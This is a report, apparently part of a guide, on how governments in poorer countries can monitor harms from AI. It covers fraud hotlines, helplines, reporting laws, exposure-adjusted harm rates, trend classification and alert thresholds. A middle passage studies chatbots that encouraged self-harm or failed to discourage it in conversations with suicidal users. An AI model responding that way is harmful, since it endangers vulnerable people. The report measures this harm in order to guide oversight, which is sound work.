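Cybercrime complaint lines are the fastest way to hear about fraud. In India, a victim calls 1930, the police enter the transaction in a shared system, and the receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the account. Victims have good reason to call within hours, while the bank may still hold their money. India's home ministry told parliament in July 2025 that people had reported about 3.6 million financial frauds in 2024, with losses of about 228 billion rupees ($2.7 billion), roughly three times the 2023 figure. The line misses people who never realise they were cheated, and harms that involve no money. The totals also don't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't. An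 Indore resident lost about $2,000 in November 2025 to a caller using an AI-generated version of a relative's voice, and the case entered the AI Incident Database no earlier than the following May.

Computer security incident response teams detect attacks on networks. Kenya's team reported 2.5 billion "cyber threat events" in the first quarter of 2025, three times as many as in the previous quarter. Most such events are probably automated probes that harm nobody, so the count is a poor measure of damage. Sensors detect an attack within minutes, but companies may take weeks to admit a breach, and the team often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. It will receive almost no reports of harms such as a faulty welfare system or a faked sexual image.

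Fraud records from banks and mobile-money companies reach the public more slowly but are better for counting cases. The Bank of Ghana's report on fraud in 2024 covers banks, savings institutions and payment companies. They recorded 16,733 cases, up from 15,865 the year before, with about 99 million cedis (roughly $7 million) at risk. The companies know about many of these cases the same day, but the public totals come out the following year. The totals can also miss victims who were tricked into approving a payment, since the transaction looks normal. If the reporting form included a box for suspected voice cloning and was due monthly, these records could become the bank returns described earlier.

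WhatsApp tip lines collect private messages that neither database covers. People forward suspicious recordings to fact-checkers, who reply with a verdict. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues studied a tip line from India's 2019 election and found that much of the most popular content reached it before appearing in large public groups. Such early arrival gives fact-checkers lead time, the time between a warning and the harm. In March 2024, India's fact-checkers opened a Deepfakes Analysis Unit on WhatsApp for audio and video that people suspect is AI-made.

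Tip lines depend on people reporting content they already doubt, so they may never receive the most convincing fakes. Much of what they receive will have nothing to do with AI. Garimella and Chauchard found AI-made content in only about two dozen of 1,858 viral messages that Indian WhatsApp users received in 2023. The share has surely risen since, because the tools have become much better and cheaper.

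Digital-rights helplines hear from people who would not go to the police, such as women whose faces someone has put into sexual images. The Digital Rights Foundation's helpline in Pakistan took 3,171 complaints in 2024, bringing its total since opening in December 2016 to about 20,000. Its staff learn of a case within about a day of the call. The complaints are few and come mostly from people who have heard of the charity, so they suit event-based surveillance better than estimating how common a harm is. Confidentiality limits what staff can pass on, but a monthly note without names would be enough for a warning.

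Labour and consumer complaints cover harms that develop slowly, and they often arrive late. Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The work ended in early 2022, and four of them petitioned Kenya's parliament about it in July 2023. Consumers rarely complain to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of people who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a government agency. A labour inspectorate's files will therefore badly understate the problem, so a warning team should also ask unions and big retailers about the complaints they receive.

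AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports are often the only source that can show for certain that criminals used a particular model, because the company has the logs. OpenAI published its report on the Ghanaian election comments in February 2025, more than two months after the vote. Each company sees only its own products and decides what to publish, and nobody has logs for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Boko Haram fighters reportedly used six companies' products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), so no single company could have seen all of their AI use.

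| Source | Example | Sees best | Misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime complaint line | India's 1930: about 3.6 million financial frauds in 2024 | New scams, money lost | Unnoticed fraud, non-financial harm | Hours |
| Incident response team | Kenya: 2.5 billion "events" in one quarter | Attacks on networks | Harm to individuals, often AI's role | Minutes from sensors, weeks from companies |
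| Bank and mobile-money records | Ghana: 16,733 cases in 2024 | Counts and amounts over time | Payments that victims approved | Same day inside the company, a year in public |
| Fact-checkers' tip line | India's 2019 election line | Rumours in private chats | Fakes that nobody doubts | Hours to days |
| Digital-rights helpline | Pakistan: 3,171 complaints in 2024 | Harassment, faked sexual images | People who don't know the charity | About a day |
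| Labour and consumer complaints | Kenya: four data workers' petition | Working conditions, unfair treatment | Most consumers, who complain to the shop | Months to years |
| AI companies' misuse reports | OpenAI on Ghana's election | Proof that someone used a given model | Rival and open-weight models | Weeks to months |

Fraud is the easiest first target, so a poor country should probably begin with the complaint line and the mobile-money companies. A tip line is worth adding before an election. If a helpline exists, including it takes little effort, since a monthly phone call is enough.

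### Who has to report AI incidents

Very few people have a legal duty to report harm from AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York required such reports as of May 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The EU is phasing in these rules. Companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and only very severe events, which they must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's similar law starts in 2027.

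Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. Organisations that use AI systems must also record and report them. The compliance deadline for most systems already in use is March 2027, but for those in health, education and finance it is September 2027. Vietnam is the most useful model for other middle-income countries, although it is too early to know whether organisations will comply.

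China and India have narrower duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to complain, as Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Illegal content in China includes a lot of political speech, so those reports serve censorship as well as safety. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency has required organisations to report many kinds of cyberattack, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The rule would not cover a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice. Brazilian legislators had proposed a duty to report but had not enacted it by mid-2025.

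The rules for reporting AI harm in the EU, California and New York don't help Malawi much, because none of them requires the reports to be made public. The EU's rules also don't require authorities to pool the reports they receive. A Malawian ministry may therefore never learn that a system it has just bought injured someone in France. The ministry could ask for that information in the purchase contract without any new law.

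Reporting duties can reduce harm if legislators draft them tightly. Wei and Heim cite research showing that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average in American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A vague AI law would probably let companies avoid reporting in the same way, particularly if it is unclear which products count as AI.

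### A form that people can fill in

A country can collect voluntary reports of AI harm long before it passes a law requiring them. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries may adapt to their own laws and policies. Shared criteria would let Zambia compare its cases with Kenya's. They would also spare a small team from inventing its own categories, which is useful because existing databases classify harm in conflicting ways, as CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out.

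Twenty-nine questions are too many for a phone call. A market trader in Lusaka who has lost money to a cloned voice can say what happened, when and where, in which language, whether the voice came by call or message, how much she lost, and whether she kept the recording. Staff can add the rest afterwards, including the type of harm, its severity, the industry and, if known, the company that built the system.

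It's better to ask the person reporting what she heard and why she believed it than whether AI was involved, because she can only guess at that. Staff could then mark AI's role as suspected, probable or confirmed, much as disease teams classify cases, and change the mark when better evidence arrives. The form should give each report one number and each event another, as the AI Incident Database does, so that staff don't count forty calls about one scam as forty scams.

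### A channel that people will use

Wei and Heim list seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make: the system's goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, how far to protect reporters' identities, and what happens after a report. Their evidence comes from nine American industries, including aviation and pharmaceuticals, which have trained staff and strong regulators. It should apply fairly well to banks and phone companies, and less well to an individual such as a trader in Lusaka.

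A reporting system must first choose between learning from mistakes and punishing them, because a bank that expects a fine will report as little as it can. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect pilots' reports, remove the names and, with some exceptions, keep the reports from being used for punishment. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Good design was evidently not enough without the industry's support, and AI companies may be no more willing to take part than the railways were. This is a reason for poor countries to start with local banks and mobile operators, which lose money to fraud themselves.

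The European poll found that people complain to whoever is nearest, so the trader's mobile-money agent should be able to take her report. The state can still offer a single phone number to back up the agents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center similarly takes reports of both oil spills and railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. With a single line, callers also don't need to know whether they have suffered a security breach, an accident or a violation of their rights, which specialists traditionally handle through separate systems.

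Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. A bank clerk who stops a payment requested by a scammer using a cloned voice learns how the scam works before anyone loses money, and should have somewhere to report it without being blamed.

Compulsory reporting suits institutions, provided that the rule states exactly what they must report. A short first notice, with details to follow, lets them report before they understand the cause. Members of the public can only be invited to report, and many will fear exposure, particularly if the report involves sexual images or the company they work for. Staff cannot call back to check a fully anonymous report, so confidentiality is the better default, with only one or two staff knowing the caller's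 name. Callers who ask can remain anonymous.

People stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it, and some American railways left their reporting scheme because they thought it ineffective. A trader who reports a suspicious voice should at least get a text message telling her what the team concluded and whether others have reported the same voice. The team will also receive many complaints about chatbots that are merely slow or rude, and it needs a written rule for passing these on to the company so that they don't take up too much of its time.

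## Telling more harm from more use

Suppose a country has opened its hotline, and a year later calls about cloned-voice fraud have doubled. The scam may have become more effective. But criminals may also be trying it on more people, or more victims may have heard of the hotline. A count of reports mixes all of these together:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of people, transactions or decisions that an AI system could harm in a given period. Harm per exposure is the number of harms divided by that number. The reporting rate is the share of harms that someone reports. Doubling any one of these doubles the number of reports, but each calls for a different response. If harm per exposure has doubled, something about the scam or the system has changed, and someone should find out what. If exposure has doubled, the existing protections may still work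 but have to reach more people. If only the reporting rate has doubled, harm has not increased and the hotline is working.

Advertising a new warning system's hotline raises the reporting rate, so the second year of data will often look alarming even if nothing has got worse. Growing awareness of India's 1930 line, for instance, may explain part of the jump in reported fraud losses in 2024, but the published totals don't show how much.

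### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A central bank counts complaints from mobile-money users who sent money after a call in a cloned voice. It receives 200 in the first year and 500 in the second. Between the two years, a radio campaign for the hotline raises the reporting rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The number of people who receive such calls also grows, from 1 million to 2 million.

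| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 200 | 500 | × 2.5 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| True cases | 10,000 | 12,500 | × 1.25 |
| People who received such a call | 1 million | 2 million | × 2 |
| Cases per 1,000 people called | 10 | 6.25 | × 0.625 |

Dividing the complaints by the reporting rate gives the true number of cases, and dividing the cases by the number of people called gives the harm per exposure. Complaints rose by 150 per cent, but victims rose by only 25 per cent, and the calls became less likely to succeed. A newspaper with only the complaint figures would report that the fraud had more than doubled.

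The result depends heavily on the 4 per cent reporting rate. If the campaign had raised the rate only to 2.5 per cent, 500 complaints would have meant 20,000 victims, and the calls would have been as successful as before. At any lower rate, the calls would have become more successful.

An ordinary survey is a poor way to measure the reporting rate. If the country has 10 million mobile-money users, 12,500 victims are one user in 800, so a survey of 2,000 users would find only two or three of them. Comparing two lists would work better. Suppose the mobile operators find 1,000 victims in their own records, and 40 of them also rang the hotline. That suggests about 4 per cent of all victims ring it. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. If people who complain to their operator are also more likely to ring the hotline, the bank will overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate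 the number of victims.

Reporting rates from abroad are only a rough guide. Mengesha and colleagues cite American research in which about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. That figure comes from surveys dating from 2005 to 2017 and may not hold for Malawi.

### Asking a question that has a number for an answer

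Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging whether an AI harm is getting worse when the data are bad. It starts with a precise "monitoring question" that has four parts, which they abbreviate to SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period.

In the invented example, the question would be how many of the mobile-money users (subject) who receive a call in a cloned voice (opportunity) lose money (risk event) per year (timeframe). "Is voice cloning getting worse?" is vaguer because it could refer to the number of calls, the number of victims or the money lost, and one of these can rise while another falls.

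A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide after a chatbot helped them. A search of an incident database would find few exact matches but many near ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. A high ratio of near matches to exact ones suggests that the analyst should widen the question. Small countries will often have this problem. Malawi might do better to ask about all fraud by callers who impersonate a relative, and record suspected voice cloning as a detail.

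### Estimating harm and exposure

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for two periods, usually consecutive years, and grades the evidence behind each estimate on a four-tier scale.

Tier 1 evidence comes directly from an authoritative source. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, so Mengesha and colleagues used the official counts of 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. No one publishes the total miles that self-driving cars cover each year, so the researchers combined an industry association's estimates with announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, to get about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4.

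Tier 3 is for harms with no usable figures, where the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and gives no estimate.

An analyst using this method can validly report that no estimate is possible, and for poorer countries this may be its most useful feature. A ministry that has received no reports of wrongful benefit cut-offs can easily conclude that none have happened. If its analyst has to write "no estimate possible", the gap in the data stays visible and someone can ask for money to fill it.

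Incident databases give only a minimum estimate of the true harm. The final answer is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm and use. In road safety, for example, good crash data do not make up for a guess about miles driven.

Mengesha and colleagues told survey respondents that evaluating one question takes an hour or two, and 35 of the 44 said they would have the time. That is encouraging for a small team, but the estimate probably assumes that the data can be found with a web search. Getting the same figures from three mobile operators could take months the first time.

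### Four trajectories

The two trends together place each question in one of four categories, or leave it unclassifiable.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent: find the cause, monitor more closely, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching, in case a safeguard fails |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the smaller group still at risk |
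| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Carry on with what seems to work |
| Unclassifiable | Either trend unclear | Either trend unclear | Get better data |

The cloned-voice example is classified as mitigating because exposure doubled while harm per exposure fell. But the country had 2,500 more victims than the year before, and a minister who sees only the word "mitigating" might well cut the fraud team's budget. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the categories don't show how large a harm is and should always appear next to the underlying estimates.

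The categories compare only two periods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) attempts to describe how a harm develops over its whole life, dividing it into six phases. It also uses rates adjusted for exposure.

Since the estimates are rough, the method also calculates how confident the analyst can be in each category. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the analyst is about 95 per cent sure that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times and classifies each draw. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5 per cent. A final adjustment moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend rises in some draws and falls in others.

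### Chatbots and self-harm

The main test of the method is to estimate the number of conversations per year in the United States in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

No one publishes counts of American chatbot users or of their conversations that show suicidal intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated both. They combined ChatGPT's weekly users, the 18 per cent of them who are American, and ChatGPT's share of all chatbot traffic to get about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

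The harm estimate uses OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave a bad reply in these conversations. The estimated share was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October. On these figures, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while exposure rose by a factor of 3. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from 60 to about 33 per cent.

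The result was "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating". These weights assume an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which the paper describes as rough estimates. For the self-driving cars, "mitigating" had a weight of 91 per cent, largely because the crash counts were much more reliable.

The estimates in the millions are probably too high, because OpenAI tested its models on conversations it described as challenging, and ordinary ones presumably went better. All of the improvement comes from the last five months of 2025 and from one company's tests of its own products. Rival chatbots had about 40 per cent of the traffic by then, and nobody knows whether they improved as much. Even so, the conclusion that the share of conversations going wrong fell looks fairly safe. By a rough calculation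 from the same figures, if no rival had improved at all, a little over 40 per cent of the 2025 conversations would have gone wrong, which is still well below 60 per cent.

Incident counts alone would have given a very different impression. A software search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025.

The same procedure, using the same uncertainty factors, gives a less clear result for the invented fraud figures, with roughly 46 per cent for "mitigating" and 43 per cent for "unclassifiable". A sensible central bank would take this as a sign that the calls are probably becoming less effective, but would try to estimate the reporting rate more precisely before telling anyone.

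### Why attacks and scams are harder

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. They relied on breach reports that the American telecoms company Verizon collects from around the world. Breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 the year after, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of most of the firms, so the fall may be noise. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Exposure was even harder to measure, since it would have to include attacks that failed or that nobody noticed.

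Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify deepfake investment scams. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI's 2025 report, the first with a section on AI, linked about 4,400 of the complaints to AI, but there is no matching figure for 2024. The only evidence on exposure was large percentage increases reported by security companies, such as a 1,300 per cent rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres, which do not measure exposure to investment scams. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that exposure was growing faster than harm, but they did not trust the numbers enough to classify the scams that way.

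The method is hard to apply to deliberate harm because it relies on records of exposure, such as miles driven, and criminals don't report how many people they try to defraud. This is a problem for poorer countries, where fraud is otherwise the easiest threat to start monitoring.

The number of people who *could* be attacked is easy to find, but using it to measure exposure can change how a threat is classified. If the number of mobile-money users in the invented example grew from 10 million to 11 million, there would be 1 victim per 1,000 users in the first year and 1.14 in the second. By this measure, exposure and harm per exposure would both be rising, and the same fraud would be classified as "escalating" instead of "mitigating".

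Both answers are correct. Each call is less likely to succeed, but the average user is more likely to lose money because there are so many more calls. The success rate per call is useful for checking whether radio warnings have taught people to hang up, while the loss rate per user matters more to a central bank deciding whether to limit transfers. An analyst should choose the denominator before seeing the results and print it beside the category.

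Mengesha and colleagues had only public data, but a government can seek private records too. Its central bank, for example, can ask every mobile operator for its records and put pressure on any that refuse.

### Figures on AI use by country

Published figures on exposure to AI threats in poorer countries mostly measure how many people use AI tools. They help with threats such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but they are nearly useless for fraud, which also reaches people who have never opened a chatbot.

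The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The most detailed comparison is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates that 27.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the "Global North" and 15.4 per cent in the "Global South" used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Use varies widely within Africa. *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption* lists Microsoft's first-quarter estimates as 23.1 per cent for South Africa, 14.8 for Egypt, 10.1 for Nigeria, 8.7 for Kenya, and below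 8 for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

Microsoft estimates AI use from data that its own products send back, adjusted for the mix of devices, internet access and population. The data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft services such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly cover Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. Where most people go online by phone, Microsoft's figure depends mostly on the adjustment. The estimate could be too high, because people with computers are richer and probably use AI more, or too low, because the data may miss people who use an assistant inside a messaging app.

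The gap in website traffic is even wider. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT on average nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, and 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries. These figures exclude other chatbots, which matters most in places like China.

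Estimates of AI use in the same country can differ widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, August 2026) compares Microsoft's figure of 8.7 per cent for Kenya with a survey in which 97.5 per cent of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month. The survey's exclusion of people who are offline cannot explain the gap, since both figures could be right only if about one Kenyan in eleven were online. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on technology than other internet users, and Microsoft may well be missing a lot of phone use. In Nigeria, a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos put adoption well above a global average of 62 per cent (Nairametrics, *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption*, 2026), compared with Microsoft's 10.1 per cent.

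An analyst using the survey figure for Kenya would calculate a harm per user many times lower than one using Microsoft's. The choice of source matters much less for trends, as long as the analyst sticks to one, because a constant error cancels out when comparing two years. Microsoft's estimate for the Global South rose by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If complaints about chatbots in a typical poorer country tripled over that time, growth in users would explain little of the increase. But people may also be using chatbots more heavily, which Microsoft's estimate would miss because it counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who asks fifty a day.

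National averages also don't show who is exposed. Mahler and colleagues report that IT workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries. Tracking harm from a farming chatbot therefore requires a count of its own users, which its operator will have.

### Counting exposure at home

Adding a few questions to an existing household or phone survey would cost little and could measure exposure to fraud, which company data cannot. In the invented example, one mobile-money user in ten received a cloned-voice call in the first year and one in five in the second. A survey of 2,000 users each year would find about 200 people who had received such a call in the first year and 400 in the second. That is enough to show the increase, even though the survey would find almost no victims.

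As on the hotline form, questions about harm should describe what happened without mentioning AI. An example is "Did someone who sounded like a relative or an official ring you for money and turn out to be an impostor?" Some of the calls reported will have been made by people imitating a voice without AI. Questions about AI use should name products, because many people won't know that a service they use counts as AI.

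Shared phones make both company data and phone surveys less reliable. A company may count a family with one handset as a single user, while a phone survey records only the person who answers, often not the one the scammer called. Household surveys can question each member separately, but they cost more and are done less often. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. People with basic phones will barely appear in data on chatbot use.

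Surveys and company data both miss AI inside other services. They don't count a borrower as using AI when her loan app scores her with a machine-learning model. The World Bank reports that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches that in the United States. Nairametrics notes that the comparison for Nigeria covers formal businesses, not the country's many informal traders. Nigerians may therefore encounter AI through their banks far more often than the 10.1 per cent figure would imply, and banks are the ones to ask how many decisions their software makes.

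Procurement records (tenders, contracts and invoices) are the best starting point for measuring governments' own use of AI. The World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries use AI mostly for supporting decisions, analysing maps and satellite images, and early warning. Citizens rarely see these systems and could not report them in a survey. Contracts show which office bought what and when, but they usually leave out free chatbots that officials use on their own initiative, free pilots from donors or vendors, and AI features added in updates to older software. Purchases by the police and the army may be secret.

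A contract also doesn't show how often an office uses the system. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when studying wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors in the United States. The best exposure figure they could find was the share of cities whose police had the technology, which was 20 per cent of a sample of 268 in 2020. From that they extrapolated a range of 25 to 56 per cent for 2025. Because their count of wrongful arrests was equally weak, they could not classify the question.

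A country that is only now buying such a system can do better by requiring a monthly count of searches, matches and stops in the contract. A similar clause that also covered successful appeals would work for software that screens benefit claims.

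## Indicators and alert thresholds

An indicator, such as the number of cloned-voice frauds that banks report each month, needs an alert threshold at which someone must check or act. Otherwise the response to a bad month depends on who happens to read the figures and how busy they are.

A leading indicator changes before the harm does, and a lagging indicator changes at the same time or later. Hotline reports from people who hung up on a caller imitating their son are a leading indicator of the money that less suspicious people will soon lose. The banks' monthly total of losses is a lagging indicator. It is usually more reliable because it counts the harm itself, but it changes only after the victims have paid. It can still give people elsewhere some warning, since a scam that has emptied wallets in Lusaka may take weeks to reach Ndola. Some leading indicators, such as tests of what a new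 model can do, may change before anyone has been harmed.

### What Nepal's river gauges measured

Nepal's flood-warning system shows that accurate measurements can stay below an alert threshold during a disaster. On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock sent a surge of water and debris down the Bhote Kosi, a river that flows from Tibet into Nepal. It killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and Tibet, according to Down To Earth (2026). Yet at Devghat, the last gauge on the river, the water peaked at 6.57 metres, below the amber warning threshold of 7.3 metres.

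Nepal had set its alert thresholds for monsoon rain, which raises rivers to heights forecasters know from past seasons. In Nepali Times' *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*, the water-policy expert Devesh Belbase points out that the thresholds were based on the river's height and not on how fast it was rising. At Devghat the river rose almost two metres in two hours, on a day when it had been falling. The gauges report six times an hour, so the data already showed the speed of the rise.

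Adding a rate-of-rise threshold would be sensible, but it would not have saved the people nearest the avalanche. By Belbase's own estimate, it could have raised the alarm before 11:30 at Malekhu, about 100 kilometres downstream, and by mid-afternoon at Devghat, about 170 kilometres downstream. The water at Malekhu had passed the ordinary height threshold by 11:20 anyway, nearly three hours after the flood entered Nepal.

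The flood destroyed the gauges further upstream while they were still showing normal readings. National Herald's *Nepal lost critical flood-monitoring stations in Bhote Koshi disaster* cites a government assessment that the wave took about seven minutes to travel the 22 kilometres from its source to the border. "No station could send us an alert on time," the hydrologist Binod Parajuli told The Kathmandu Post, as The Daily Jagran's *Nepal Floods* (2026) reports. Forecasters learned of the flood through event-based surveillance rather than the gauge indicator, when the district office rang them at about 9:00. By 9:16 they had sent text warnings to 679,295 phones.

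The missing readings were also a warning sign. The gauge at the border stopped reporting at 8:40, and the next one, 15 kilometres downstream, stopped at 8:50. When one gauge stops reporting, the cause is usually a fault. A rule that treated the loss of two neighbouring gauges as an emergency would have raised the alarm when the second gauge missed its next reading at about 9:00, around the same time as the phone call.

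A team watching for AI threats needs one threshold for the total number of reports and another for how fast that total is growing. For example, a central bank that reacts only to months with more than 100 fraud complaints would miss a new scam that goes from none to 12 in a week. The team also needs a rule for missing data, because a mobile operator that stops sending its monthly return may be overwhelmed or have something to hide.

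### False alarms from chance

Watching for sudden rises brings a new problem, because small numbers jump about on their own. Suppose, in an invented example, that a hotline receives an average of 2 reports a month about one scam, and that nothing about the scam is changing. If the reports are independent of each other, the chance of receiving exactly k of them in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

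chance of k reports = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average (2), e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The formula gives 13.5 per cent for no reports, 27.1 per cent each for one and two, 18.0 per cent for three and 9.0 per cent for four. These add up to 94.7 per cent, so the hotline will receive 5 or more reports in about one month in 19, even though the scam has not changed.

One false alarm every year and a half would be manageable, but a team that watches 20 such indicators should expect about one a month (20 × 0.053). The team can raise the threshold, but it will then take longer to notice a scam that really is growing. The table shows what happens if the true average doubles from 2 reports a month to 4.

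| Alert at | False alarms from 20 indicators | Chance of noticing a doubling in a given month | Average wait to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reports | About 1 a month | 37% | Just under 3 months |
| 6 reports | 1 every 3 months | 21% | Nearly 5 months |
| 7 reports | 1 every 11 months | 11% | 9 months |

Combining two months of reports separates real growth from noise better than raising the threshold does. If 4 reports are expected over two months, chance alone produces 9 or more about 2 per cent of the time. If the scam has become twice as common, the total reaches 9 about 41 per cent of the time. The drawback is having to wait for the second month.

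Reports come in clusters, so chance alarms are more common than the formula suggests. One radio programme about a scam can prompt a dozen calls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that deepfake cases in the AI Incident Database varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model allows. With that much variation, an indicator averaging 2 reports a month would reach 5 in about 10 per cent of months, so 20 such indicators would give about two false alarms a month. Once a team has two or three years of its own records, it should count how often each threshold would have triggered an alarm instead of relying on the formula.

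Late reports make the latest month look quieter than it was. If 60 per cent of a month's reports normally arrive by the end of it, then 6 reports so far imply about 10 in total (6 ÷ 0.6), and the team should compare the 10 with the threshold. Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting. Half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 reached the database within a day, but it took four months to collect nearly 98 per cent of them. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) told an American government workshop that nowcasting AI incidents is possible but "also super hard".

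### Why most alerts can be false

A hotline or news scan produces far more signals than anyone can investigate, so software or junior staff have to pick out the ones worth checking. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of harmless signals that don't. An analyst reviewing an alert mainly wants to know how likely it is to be real. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common real threats are.

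Suppose 1,000 signals arrive in a month and 20 of them are real. A filter with 80 per cent sensitivity catches 16 of the 20. With 95 per cent specificity, it also raises alerts for 49 of the 980 harmless signals. The analyst receives 65 alerts, of which 16 (about 25 per cent) are real. The filter has sorted 947 of the 1,000 signals correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate even though about three-quarters of its alerts are false.

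The analyst then spends perhaps half an hour on each alert, calling the person who reported it and listening to the recording. Suppose she keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real | False | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals received | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Alerts from the filter | 16 | 49 | 65 | 25% |
| Alerts after the analyst's check | 14.4 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 75% |

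About four days of one person's work triples the share of alerts that are real, but the system now misses five or six of the 20 real threats, four at the filter and one or two at the check.

The same filter's alerts are more reliable when real threats are common. If 200 of the 1,000 signals were real, it would raise 160 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 80 per cent of its alerts would be real. A tip line may see a similar share of real threats in the week before an election. Unchecked alerts would then deserve more trust than in a quiet month, when the team also has more time to check them.

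### How sure to be before acting

Whether 25 per cent is good enough depends on what the government would do in response to the alert. Let p be the chance that the harm is coming, H the loss if nobody acts, L the part of H that acting would avoid, and C the cost of acting, which the government pays whether or not the harm comes.

expected loss without acting = p × H

expected loss with acting = C + p × (H − L)

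Acting is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. The p × H on each side cancels, which leaves p × L > C, or:

p > C ÷ L

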